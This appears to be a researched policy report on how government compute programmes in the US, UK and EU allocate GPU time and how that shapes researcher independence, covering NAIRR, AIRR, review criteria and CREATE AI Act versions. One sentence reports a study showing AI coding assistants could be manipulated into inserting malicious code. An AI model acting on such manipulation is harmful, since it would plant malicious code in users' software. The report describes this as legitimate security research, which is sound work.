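# How government shared research compute programmes set priorities and affect researcher independence

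## What is public AI computing, and what is researcher independence?

Public AI computing is computing power, or compute, that a government wholly or partly pays for and shares among researchers who could not afford it on their own. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Researchers use them to train, run and study AI models. Shared compute programmes award allocations, which are set amounts of computing time for a stated project and period, and rarely give out money. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU working for one hour.

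The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) began as a pilot in January 2024. It combines government supercomputers with cloud time, software and model access that companies contribute. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators served in the first two and a half years. NSF is now paying $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre.

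Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and smaller firms use them free of charge, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Universities are the heaviest users. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports 414 projects from 43 universities.

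EuroHPC, the European programme, began in 2018 and buys supercomputers that researchers can use across national borders. The EU and its member states split the cost. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the programme's budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027.

Governments have shared large computers since the late twentieth century, at first for work such as climate modelling and nuclear weapons simulation. Davies and Vipra wrote *Computing Commons* (2025) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on AI and society. The study sorts current schemes into four types.

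| Type | What the government does | Examples | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, general-purpose | Builds large supercomputers for many sciences | US Department of Energy machines; EuroHPC | Money may spread too thinly across kinds of compute |
| Direct, AI-focused | Provides GPU-heavy machines for AI work | AIRR; NAIRR | Purchases can entrench dominant suppliers |
| Decentralised | Links many smaller centres, public or private | China's municipal data centres; India's Open Cloud Compute | Nobody has yet tried it at very large scale |
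| Market-based | Subsidises time on commercial machines | Vouchers under the IndiaAI mission | Subsidies may simply enrich incumbent firms |

In practice, the categories overlap. Davies and Vipra class NAIRR as direct provision, but its pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. They also distinguish five ways of delivering compute: state ownership and operation, arm's-length public bodies, partnerships with companies, private supply with public funding, and vouchers. Most schemes mix several of these. The mix matters for independence because a government that relies on other people's machines gives up some say over who uses them and how.

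### From a machine to a running job

A public computing programme can buy machines, pay a university centre to expand an existing machine, or get computing time from companies. NAIRR does the last two. ACCESS, an older NSF programme for sharing research computers, reports in *Investing in the Future of Research* that NSF paid for 208 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and 64 of its H200s at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, according to NSF's list of partners.

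The researcher then writes a request of up to three pages. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a training session for applicants, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) warn against the language of an ordinary grant proposal and ask for calculations. In one request they present as excellent, the team had measured a single training run at about 500 GPU-hours on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. It expected to need 200 runs and split them between two machines with different types of chip, requesting 50,000 GPU-hours on the first and 25,000 hours on the second.

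At least two reviewers read each request in a monthly round. They consider how well it fits the programme's focus areas, whether the approach is feasible, whether the team is ready to start, and whether the estimate is sound. Approved requests go to a matching committee with a representative from every resource supplier. The committee assigns a machine and can reduce the hours or substitute a different machine. Applicants hear within three months, and the operator then needs one to three weeks to set up access.

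After that, the work resembles work on any university cluster. The researcher installs software, submits a job to a queue and waits until the scheduling system finds free chips. Later, the researcher files progress reports and a final report. Smaller requests move faster. NAIRR responds within two weeks to applications for a "start-up" allocation, which lasts up to three months on one resource. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at Cornell University used a start-up allocation to build KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can tie and untie knots, and presented the results at a leading AI conference.

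### The gap between universities and companies

Universities need these programmes because they cannot afford enough chips themselves. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compares orders for Nvidia's H100, then the best AI chip on sale. Harvard had bought 384, Princeton had announced 300 and the University of Texas at Austin 600, which put them among the best-equipped universities in the world. In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. Academics with access to GPUs typically had between one and eight.

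Newer figures on output show the same pattern. Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and universities produced 15, by Klyman and colleagues' count. In 2025 the companies' share exceeded 90 per cent, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). Counting models favours organisations that can afford to train large ones, which plenty of good research doesn't require, but it does show who can run experiments at the largest scale.

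It is hard to establish how much computing capacity NAIRR adds, because the usual figure relies mostly on Summit, a supercomputer that was due to retire in October 2024. Nagar and Eaves gave that figure in August 2025 as about 3.77 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), or roughly 5,000 H100s. *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, published a year earlier by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave the same figure for the machines available in April 2024. Summit provided about 87.5 per cent of that capacity, and without it the total falls to the equivalent of about 600 H100s.

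New machines have filled part of the gap. The government-funded systems that Michael and Middelkoop listed for applicants in September 2025 no longer include Summit, but five of them hold a total of 1,360 H100-generation chips, alongside older GPUs. NAIRR projects get only a share of the time on these five systems. According to ACCESS, the two Illinois systems, Delta and DeltaAI, provide NAIRR with 2.6 million A100-equivalent GPU-hours a year. About 300 A100s running continuously would deliver the same amount. Company credits add to this. Even so, Meta's 2024 announcement alone covered more than 250 times as many H100s as the five systems have H100-generation chips.

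The consultancy Technopolis estimated for the government that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced compute, and Salmon reports that national facilities account for just under a third of academic use. The true shares may be lower, because Technopolis's survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines. Technopolis also projects that overall demand for AI compute will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, while the government has promised to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030.

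Sources disagree about how scarce public compute already is. In *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government says there is an "acute under-provision" of it. London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated AIRR's first phase, found that capacity had met users' demand in that period, though it saw signs of strain as new groups arrived. Both may be right, because users' demand doesn't include researchers who never applied. The machines also age quickly. Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth in the world ranking within a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), a study commissioned by NSF, warns that user numbers and hardware costs in the United States are outpacing public investment. When compute is this scarce, somebody has to choose among worthwhile projects.

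### How an allocation differs from a grant

A professor can usually choose whether to spend a cash grant on hiring a student, buying a server, or renting time from the cheapest cloud company. An allocation provides only computing, so researchers need other money to pay the people who write the code and analyse the results. NAIRR asks applicants to name any related grant. A researcher who loses that grant may keep the GPU-hours but have no money to pay the people who would use them.

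Allocations also expire. A NAIRR research project gets twelve months, and PSC, the Pittsburgh supercomputing centre, tells its users that an extension depends partly on whether the machine has time available. A doctorate takes several years, so a student who depends on NAIRR throughout will face reviewers more than once, perhaps under different focus areas.

An allocation also ties researchers to a particular machine and its operator. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends choosing a single resource unless the work requires several sites. Software tuned for one kind of chip may need substantial changes before it runs well on another, so moving in the middle of a project takes time, and the allocation is not extended to make up for it.

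The supply of computing resources can also stop. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list appears to place the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds under the heading "On Pause", which narrowed the choice for new projects, though existing ones may have kept their access. *NAIRR Program*, from ALCF, a computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, includes a call for proposals that opened in May 2024 and warned applicants that some resources might leave the pilot once projects had taken up what their suppliers had pledged.

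The operator of a shared machine maintains it and often supplies expert help. This support is valuable in a field where graduate students spend much of their time repairing their groups' own clusters, as *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes. But an allocation makes the researcher depend on more decisions by other people, and at shorter intervals, than a multi-year grant would.

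### Five parts of independence

Researcher independence is the freedom to work without needing a sponsor to approve the conclusions. It has five parts: choosing the question, choosing the method, publishing, continuing the work, and criticising the sponsor. A programme can expand one of these freedoms while restricting another, so a single label such as "independent" or "captured" is not very informative.

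Access to computing affects which questions researchers choose to study. Gil and Jha, who summarised the views of AI and computing specialists at a workshop for NSF, report that academics were already fitting their research agendas to the machines they could get. Public compute loosens that constraint but adds another, because NAIRR reviews proposals partly on their fit with its focus areas and gives lower priority to projects outside them.

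Limits on method are less visible. The AI research that needs the most compute is often exploratory, and its approach changes as results come in, but teams competing for compute must state in advance what they will do and what they expect to obtain. Gil and Jha think this may put AI researchers at a disadvantage. Hardware also limits the methods researchers can use. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer has no GPUs, which some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees now regard as the wrong choice. Researchers who are awarded online access to a commercial model can put questions to it but cannot study its internal workings.

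Public programmes compare well on freedom to publish with the main alternative, which is access through companies. Some academics reach far larger clusters through internships and joint projects with companies such as Google and Meta, but Gil and Jha note that they cannot always publish or share the work. NAIRR requires open results. EuroHPC gives research projects free access and requires them to publish, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). These requirements still constrain researchers and may deter teams with sensitive data, but they also make it harder to suppress awkward findings.

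Public computing is weaker on continuation. A group that owns its cluster knows the machine will be there next month. Gil and Jha found that researchers value this highly because their students have to graduate on time and AI conference deadlines come one after another. Some accept limited equipment to keep control. A twelve-month allocation on a shared queue doesn't offer comparable assurance, even when everyone involved acts properly.

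Freedom to criticise the sponsor is the hardest part of independence to observe, because a researcher who decides to keep quiet leaves no trace. A project may also have several sponsors: the agency, the centre that runs the machine and the company that donated the time. NAIRR lets applicants who want only government-funded machines hide their requests from non-government partners. Applicants might choose this because they worry about offending a company, but they might also want to protect commercial secrets. NSF has publicised a NAIRR project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed how AI coding assistants could be manipulated into inserting malicious code. That is encouraging, but an agency can more easily publicise criticism of a class of products than criticism of a named donor or of the agency itself.

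### Steering and interference

Almost every public funder steers research by favouring some topics over others through published aims and selection rules. Interference means refusing, stopping or altering particular research because its conclusions or author are unwelcome.

Suppose a linguist asks a national programme for 40,000 GPU-hours to study how language models handle dialects. The reviewers consider the project sound, but the programme favours health, energy and manufacturing that year and gives the hours to projects in those fields. This is steering, because the priorities were public before the linguist applied, they were the same for every applicant, and nobody asked what the study was likely to find. The linguist has still lost some practical freedom to choose a research question, and may fairly argue that the priorities are foolish.

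Now suppose a team already has an allocation and uses it to test a chatbot that a ministry has installed to advise people on benefits. The team finds that the chatbot regularly misinforms disabled claimants and posts a paper online. A week later an official calls the computing centre, which closes the team's account six months early. This is interference, because the decision singled out one project and was made in response to its findings. It would still be interference if the centre described the closure as a routine review of capacity, but it would be much harder to prove.

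A third invented case is borderline. One government makes the effect of AI on employment a priority area, and its successor drops it after winning an election. Existing allocations run their full term, but new requests on the subject start to fail. This looks like steering, and voters are entitled to a government that spends public money on its own aims. But suppose ministers dropped the area because study after study had predicted job losses in an industry they had promised to protect. They would then be acting against a whole field, instead of one team, because of its unwelcome conclusions. The published rule would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing the ministers' reasons, the timing, and having some idea of whether neighbouring topics with more convenient findings had remained priorities.

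That information is seldom available in real cases. NAIRR's 2024 call named climate among its focus areas, and the September 2025 list did not. The president had changed in between, but the two lists alone do not show why climate was left out. Short allocations make the problem worse. Where awards last a year, a government can remove a subject from its machines within about twelve months without cancelling any projects, so no researcher will have a termination letter as evidence.

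## Who sets the aims of the US programme?

The executive branch sets NAIRR's aims, mainly through NSF, because Congress had not passed a law establishing the programme as of September 2026. Congress authorised a task force in 2020, and in January 2023 the task force recommended building NAIRR, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024). President Biden ordered the pilot in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NSF continued the pilot.

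NSF can therefore change what the computing time is for by publishing a new call, without a vote in Congress. The White House can also press NSF for changes, and no statute protects any particular aim.

### From the White House to the reviewers

The White House works mostly through plans and orders, which NSF then turns into programme documents. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended that NAIRR get a lean and sustainable operating body. Less than two months later, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for one and cited the plan's recommendation twice.

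NSF has also tied itself to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Brian Stone, the NSF chief of staff who was then performing the director's duties, issued an agency statement on advancing the administration's AI priorities through the mission. Bruch reports that Ashley Atkins, deputy director of NAIRR's new operations centre, describes the centre as specifically aligned with the mission. On its *Super Intelligence* page, named after the administration's new term for AI, NSF presents its research investments as a way to drive American leadership and economic competitiveness. These statements give NSF's staff a clear idea of what the administration wants from the programme, although none of them is an instruction to accept or refuse a particular project.

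NSF and its partner agencies set NAIRR's goals and requirements, and the operations centre has to write its plans to match. A programme management office within NSF oversees NAIRR. It belongs to the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, the division responsible for shared research computing, and other federal agencies may lend it staff. The partner agencies, of which there were 14 in 2025, also sit on a steering committee, where they can comment on strategic direction.

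NSF announced in September 2026 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the operations centre, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein of San Diego will direct it. The award is $35 million, or about $7 million a year. The centre will build a national web portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply computers, data and models. NSF also expects it to work with three related programmes, including one that sets up regional AI computing hubs.

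The centre will have much less say over what the resource is for. NSF ruled out spending the award on the centre's own research, on buying or operating the machines researchers use, or on running competitions to select those machines. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. Renewal will depend partly on "NAIRR priorities", which gives the centre a good reason to stay close to them if it hopes to be renewed.

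The centre could gain more influence by taking over the review of requests. Separate teams from the pilot still manage that work, and within a year the centre must propose keeping them, replacing them or combining the two approaches. NSF's management office has to approve any transfer, which must then take at least six months and finish within two years of the award. The San Diego and Texas centres may therefore be running the process that decides who gets computing time by about autumn 2028. That would not entitle them to rewrite the aims, but recruiting reviewers and writing their guidance would give the centres some influence over how reviewers apply those aims.

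Reviewers can decide whether a project fits a focus area, but they cannot add one. Deciding whether a project fits often takes judgement. For example, a study of why a diagnostic model misleads doctors could count as health research or as AI safety research. In early 2024, that classification could determine whether a project belonged to the programme's main theme or had only secondary status.

### What NSF asked researchers to work on

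The NAIRR Pilot opened its first call in early 2024 with one theme, "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", which echoed the title of Biden's order. The theme was broad. Researchers could propose to test and validate AI systems, make models more accurate while controlling bias, make them easier to interpret, protect privacy, defend models against attack, or work on ensuring that models align with societal values and obey safety guarantees. Many of these projects would not have looked like AI safety research to a specialist, since almost any machine-learning team can say it is trying to make a model more accurate.

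The pilot's research areas already included health care, the environment, infrastructure and AI education, but the first call admitted projects on them only "secondarily", and projects in other fields had the same status.

This arrangement ended within months. ALCF lists eight cross-cutting focus areas and five domain-specific ones for the call that opened on 6 May 2024. Most of the cross-cutting areas concern ways of using AI in science, such as combining it with simulations, exploring complex datasets with large models, and building open-source foundation models for specific applications. Foundation models are large general models that others adapt to particular tasks. Two other cross-cutting areas overlap with the old theme. One includes training scholars in the responsible use of AI, and the other covers privacy-preserving work with sensitive data.

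One of the five domain areas covers safety, reliability, security and privacy together. The other four are health, including cancer treatment; agriculture, water and the electricity grid; advanced manufacturing; and environmental and climate problems. AI safety researchers, who had been part of the first call's main audience, now competed with people from all of these fields. The list doesn't set quotas, though, so the thirteen areas won't necessarily get equal shares of the machine time.

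The calls also determine who can apply. The May 2024 call is open to researchers and educators at American universities, non-profits and government bodies, and to start-ups and small firms that have a federal grant. An independent researcher with only a personal email address cannot apply, even if their project closely matches a focus area.

The September 2025 document served a different purpose, because NSF wrote it for organisations bidding to run the operations centre. In it, NSF gives NAIRR four goals:

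- to accelerate AI research and discoveries made with AI;
- to expand the AI workforce and train new researchers and educators;
- to increase the capacity and use of public and private AI resources;
- to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust".

Safety is no longer one of the named goals, although the fourth goal covers part of safety researchers' work. National competition is much more prominent. NSF begins its case for the programme with "unchallenged U.S. leadership in AI" and describes NAIRR as a partnership to accelerate innovation and national competitiveness.

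These goals were still in place a year later, and Bruch repeats all four in her account of the award. But in its own announcement, NSF wrote of contributing to American leadership in science and technology and did not mention safety, security or trust.

It is harder to tell what has happened to the focus areas for researchers. The September 2025 list for applicants left out climate, but ALCF still had the full May 2024 list on its website in July 2026, possibly because it had left an old page online. An applicant who read both would have had reason to wonder whether a climate project still counted as a priority.

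### What the review criteria favour

Four of the six criteria in the first call also appear in Michael and Middelkoop's 2025 guidance, so they have lasted longer than the original theme.

Reviewers first consider how well a project fits the call. This favours researchers whose subject NSF has already named and, to some extent, those who are good at describing their subject in NSF's terms.

They also look for readiness and "potential for near-term progress", which favours teams that already have their code, data and staff. This mattered most in the first round, because the NAIRR Pilot wanted projects to finish within six months and expected updates after one month and three months. A group could check an existing model for bias in that time, but would have found it much harder to train many models from scratch to see when deceptive behaviour emerges. The pilot offered to refer longer projects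 to other programmes. Awards have lasted twelve months since May 2024, which helps, but a team that needs three months to hire someone still looks weaker than one that can start immediately.

The feasibility criterion favours methods with a record of success. Reviewers also ask whether a project needs advanced computing, which reserves scarce machines for work that a laptop or a small university cluster couldn't handle. As a result, NAIRR gives little support to experiments that need little computing, including some valuable ones on small models.

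Another criterion is the team's experience with advanced computing and data management. In the first call, applicants had to say which systems they had recently used and how large the applications they ran were. This protects expensive machines from people who might waste them, but it works against the programme's aim of reaching researchers who have lacked access. Newcomers can now use the small start-up allocations to build a record.

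The last criterion is the estimate of computing and storage needs. It favours work for which the team can say in advance how many runs it will need and how large each will be.

None of the six directly assesses how important the science is. NAIRR relies partly on other funders for that judgement. Requests from projects without an existing peer-reviewed grant must go through an extra merit review. This sensibly avoids judging the same science twice, but it makes access easier for grant-holders and brings the grant agencies' priorities into decisions about computing time. If an agency stops funding a subject, researchers in that field face the extra review at NAIRR even when the focus areas stay the same.

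The criteria do not cover a project's likely conclusions, so as written they steer research without interfering in it. The pilot also publishes the title, abstract and lead researcher of every project it supports. This shows outsiders what kinds of work get support, but not which subjects the reviewers turned down.

### The CREATE AI Act

Congress could settle NAIRR's aims in a statute, and members have been trying to do so since 2023. Their bills are all called the CREATE AI Act, but the purposes have changed between versions. In the table, a committee substitute is a new text with which a committee replaces the original bill.

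| Version | Number of purposes | Safe or trustworthy AI as a purpose | Testing AI systems as a purpose | Preference in computing time for safety and related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.2714 as introduced, July 2023 | Four | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S.2714 committee substitute, July 2024 | Five | Yes, as "trustworthy" | Yes | No |
| H.R. 2385 as introduced, March 2025 | Four | No | Yes | Yes |
| S.4441 as introduced, April 2026 | Two | No | No | No |
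| H.R. 2385 committee substitute, June 2026 | Three | No | No | No |

Two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, introduced S.2714. Its first purpose was to spur innovation and advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and development. Its other purposes were greater research capacity, the testing of AI systems developed and deployed in the United States, and wider access, including for groups historically underrepresented in science and technology.

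A later clause would have mattered more to safety researchers. It would have required NAIRR's managers to give a "significant percentage" of each year's computing time to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness. When demand exceeded supply, these projects would also have had priority in the ranking of applications. But the guarantee was loose, because the senators didn't specify a percentage. They also extended the preference to projects on any other topic that were shown to be in the public interest, which a cancer researcher could have argued as easily as a safety researcher.

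S.2714 would also have given the White House a formal role in running NAIRR. The director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy would have chaired a steering subcommittee and chosen its members. The subcommittee would have approved the operating plan jointly with NSF and directed the operator on how to allocate resources.

In July 2024 the Senate commerce committee voted to replace the bill's entire text, and it sent the new version to the full Senate that December. The new version made trustworthy AI a separate purpose and kept the testing of AI systems, but it dropped the reserved share of computing time, the priority ranking and a section on scientific integrity. It also removed the subcommittee chaired by the White House and gave most of its duties to NSF's management office. The U.S. Senate file prints the old text, marked as deleted, before the new text, so readers can mistake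 the deleted provisions for the committee's position.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reused much of the 2023 text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (H.R. 2385), restoring the reserved share, the priority ranking and the White House's role. They replaced safe and trustworthy AI as a purpose with cutting-edge research and the "strategic development" of AI capabilities. FedScoop reported that Obernolte promoted the bill on the grounds of innovation, the workforce and American leadership. H.R. 2385 therefore combined competitive language with the strongest preference for safety projects of any version so far, which makes it risky to infer a bill's effects from its opening purposes alone.

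The four senators tried again in April 2026 with a much shorter bill, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), or S.4441. NAIRR would have two purposes: to advance AI research and research that uses AI, and to develop AI skills in the American workforce. The head of NSF's management office would set up the application process, with no instruction to favour any subject. NAIRR would still have to offer testbeds, which are facilities for trying out and measuring AI systems, but testing AI systems would no longer be one of its purposes.

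The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), adopted in June, took a similar course. It kept S.4441's two purposes and added a third, expanding the country's capacity for AI research. The administrative duties still cover some safety concerns. NSF's director would have to review NAIRR's resources for safety, privacy and ethical concerns, and the operator would have to train new users on safety and trustworthiness. The substitute again omitted the reserved share and priority ranking. In its record of the meeting, the committee says the substitute makes "conforming and technical changes", a phrase it used for every substitute it adopted that day.

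The House version would also let the executive branch decide whether NAIRR goes ahead, because NSF's director would establish it only after judging the pilot a success. S.4441 would require the director to establish it within a year of the bill becoming law. Both versions would also let NSF's director and the White House science office jointly make new kinds of organisation eligible for NAIRR.

The committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB2385*, still showed that vote as the last recorded action in early September, and lists 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors. The unanimous vote does not guarantee that the bill will become law. The same committee approved an earlier House version, H.R. 5077, in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press, but that bill was never enacted. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House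 would take up the new bills before the current Congress ends, according to her office. Any that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

Roll Call (2026) reports that Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a draft that would put NAIRR into law as part of a wider AI package. The package would override many state AI laws, which is far more divisive than giving universities access to computing, so NAIRR's legal basis could depend on a dispute that has little to do with research.

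### Was safety downgraded?

The wider scope introduced in May 2024 looks planned. The NAIRR Pilot had described the first round as an "initial call" and had already named health, the environment, infrastructure and education among its research areas. All four appear in some form in the later list. The change also seems unlikely to have been an attack on safety research, because it happened under Biden, whose executive order had supplied the original theme. Safety research is still listed first among the five domain areas, though its position may not indicate priority.

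That explanation does not account for the documents of 2025 and 2026. By then the programme was already broad, and NSF could have kept "safety" in its goals without excluding anyone. The fourth goal names interpretability, which the May 2024 focus areas did not, so researchers who study the inner workings of models may find it more welcoming. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities or loss of control have less wording they can cite. They can cite "trust", but that word also covers a company's efforts to make customers comfortable with its chatbot.

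The bills give stronger evidence of a downgrade, though the change of president cannot explain all of it. A Senate committee with a Democratic chair dropped the preference for safety projects in July 2024, while Biden was president, and a Republican sponsor put it back in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. S.4441 also cut almost everything, including provisions on civil liberties and underrepresented groups. A short bill gives opponents less to object to, and this may be the only reason for the cuts.

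Members of the House Science Committee were still interested in AI risks. At the same meeting, they approved a separate AI security bill, H.R. 9363, with amendments on interpretability research and on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. A government testing centre would do much of that work. This would help the government examine AI systems, but it wouldn't give university teams any GPU-hours to check the government's conclusions or to study something the centre has ignored.

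It seems that NSF widened a narrow first call more or less as intended, and that safety later became less prominent in the programme's stated goals and in the bills meant to make it permanent. The guaranteed share never became law, so safety researchers have not lost a legal entitlement. They may have lost computing time, but the wording of calls and bills cannot establish that. Sorting the pilot's published awards by subject and date would be a better test, especially if NSF also published the number of GPU-hours each project received.

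## How does the UK choose projects for its AI supercomputers?

A ministry sets AIRR's priorities, and until July 2026 that was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, handles most applications. The current rules developed from an allocation model in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap*, which ministers presented to Parliament in July 2025.

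DSIT thought the people who allocated time on Britain's supercomputers had until then put keeping the machines busy ahead of getting results, "favouring high throughput rather than high impact". These aims can conflict because thousands of small, routine jobs will keep a supercomputer full day and night, while one large training run may need hundreds of chips at once, and some of them have to stand idle until the rest come free. DSIT also considered the old system slow and hard to navigate, particularly for people working in AI or across disciplines.

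The complaint is plausible, though DSIT gave no figures for good projects that had lost out. One advantage of usage over impact as a goal is that an operator can measure it. A system that selects for impact has to rely on forecasts because the projects haven't started, and DSIT wanted the forecasters to favour the government's own priorities.

### National priorities and big bets

The allocation model has five principles. Projects that match national priorities come first, and large, transformative programmes take precedence over small ones ("big bets over small wins"). Decisions should be quick, and the government can redirect the machines to urgent needs such as a public health threat. The fifth principle is "Inclusivity, but not equality", which means that AIRR is open to all kinds of user but gives more capacity to the most credible plans with the clearest outcomes, rather than spreading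 it thinly.

If a fixed number of GPU-hours goes to fewer, larger projects, more researchers must either join somebody else's programme or go without computing time. Large programmes also need a plan that many partners can agree on, which suits some research questions better than others.

DSIT divided AIRR's capacity into tracks. A general-use track gives short allocations to academic, public-sector and business users, with a simpler application process to encourage newcomers. A mission-driven track offers longer access through calls on themes the government has chosen, such as nuclear fusion and medical research.

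Two government bodies also have dedicated tracks, which are shares of the machines that they allocate themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The Sovereign AI Unit was set up with up to £500 million to build up British AI companies. Even an academic with a strong proposal can use these shares only if one of the two bodies chooses to support the work.

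The tracks have since become separate routes. The table draws on the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* guidance, *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) and *AI open access call* (2026), and on the Sovereign AI Unit's website.

| Route | Main users | GPU-hours per award | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing their code | Up to 10,000 over three months | Anything within AIRR's broad remit |
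| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 over three months | AI products not yet on the market |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Experienced teams | 50,000 to 150,000 over six months | New algorithms, AI-assisted workflows, data and early products |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | Researchers and firms | 200,000 to 1 million | Five named sciences, plus AI-driven discovery |
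| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and firms | 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or twelve months | Six priority areas |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups | Up to 1 million in the first round | AI the unit considers strategically significant |

Gateway leaves researchers the most freedom. UKRI's *AIRR Gateway route* describes it as an open and flexible way for applicants to pursue their own ideas. But 10,000 GPU-hours is about what five chips deliver in three months, which is enough for a trial but rarely for a large study. In the summer of 2026, an academic could request up to 10,000 hours through Gateway or at least 50,000 through the open access call. A project that needed 30,000 fitted neither route, so its leader would have had to shrink or enlarge the plan.

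### One request, from form to decision

Suppose a materials scientist at a British university wants 400,000 GPU-hours to train a model that predicts how battery materials wear out. That is about 46 GPUs running continuously for a year. She applies to the open access call, which closed on 17 July 2026 and offered time on Isambard-AI, the larger of AIRR's original two machines.

UKRI first checks that the project leader is eligible. An academic project leader must be employed at lecturer level or above, or in an equivalent post, and their contract must outlast the project unless they have some other substantial relationship with the university. Many junior researchers would therefore need a senior colleague to lead the projects they design. A university can submit any number of applications.

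Companies, unlike universities, face a further test because free computing time counts as a subsidy. For a feasibility study, a small firm can receive computing time worth up to 70 per cent of the project's eligible costs. If the computing time is worth £70,000, those costs must total at least £100,000, and the firm must cover the other £30,000. The limit falls to 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product.

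UKRI also checks that the project is within the call's remit. The six priority areas are medical research, materials science, quantum technology, fusion energy, engineering biology and a broader category called AI for scientific discovery.

The materials scientist's project easily fits the priority areas, but a historian who wants to train a model on parish records would have to present the work as AI for scientific discovery. That might succeed, because this area includes new algorithms, software tools and AI-assisted workflows, and the list is not exhaustive. The area's description largely repeats the terms of the old Innovator route, which was not tied to particular sciences. Reviewers would still have to score how well the historian's project matched the government's priorities.

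The government's own evidence suggests that the six scientific areas leave out some of AIRR's likely users. Technopolis's study of demand examined five years of publications and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent. Salmon reports the study's conclusion that future demand will probably be spread across many fields. However, references to AI are only a rough guide to how many GPU-hours researchers need, and a field that starts with very few can show a high growth rate.

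Reviewers score the proposal on four criteria. The first is whether it matches a priority area and promises credible results. The second is whether it is ambitious or novel, or would be impossible without AIRR. The third is whether the team has used GPUs before and can prove that the research needs more computing next. The fourth is how the team will handle ethical issues. Unlike NAIRR's reviewers, they judge the ambition of the science directly. But experience helps, as it does in the American programme, so a newcomer may need a Gateway award first.

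Applicants review each other's proposals, with UKRI sending each applicant up to five to assess. UKRI then places every application in one of three tiers. Projects in the top tier get computing hours first. Those in the middle tier share what is left, with a lottery if there aren't enough hours, and those in the bottom tier get none.

A joint team from UKRI and the ministry makes the final decision. Before that, UKRI shares applications with the ministry so that it can take part in the assessment. The published rules do not specify when the team may depart from the reviewers' ranking. Officials could therefore influence individual awards, which is in tension with the Haldane principle, the British convention that researchers should judge individual proposals.

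If her application succeeds, she receives an offer letter, accepts the terms and logs in. The earliest start date was 24 August, 38 days after the deadline. UKRI won't accept a request to delay the start significantly, and it sets quotas on how quickly projects use their hours.

### How much computing time was on offer?

The call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours. That would have covered 160 projects at the minimum award of 50,000 hours, or five at the maximum of 1.4 million with a million hours left for smaller awards. Twenty projects the size of the materials scientist's would have used the whole budget. The published range therefore gives little indication of how many teams the government expected to support.

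Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips. Running them all for the 8,760 hours in a year would produce about 47.7 million GPU-hours, so the call amounts to roughly 17 per cent of one year's theoretical maximum. The real share is somewhat higher because faults and maintenance reduce the available hours, but most of the machine's time was still for other users.

A single award at the maximum would take 17.5 per cent of the budget. Its effect may be greater within its review pool, because UKRI divides applicants into pools and gives each a separate share of the hours. If there were four equal pools, for example, each would have 2 million hours and could support only one project of the largest size, 1.4 million hours. A second team asking for that much could lose to the first even if another pool had spare hours and weaker proposals.

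### Review by fellow applicants

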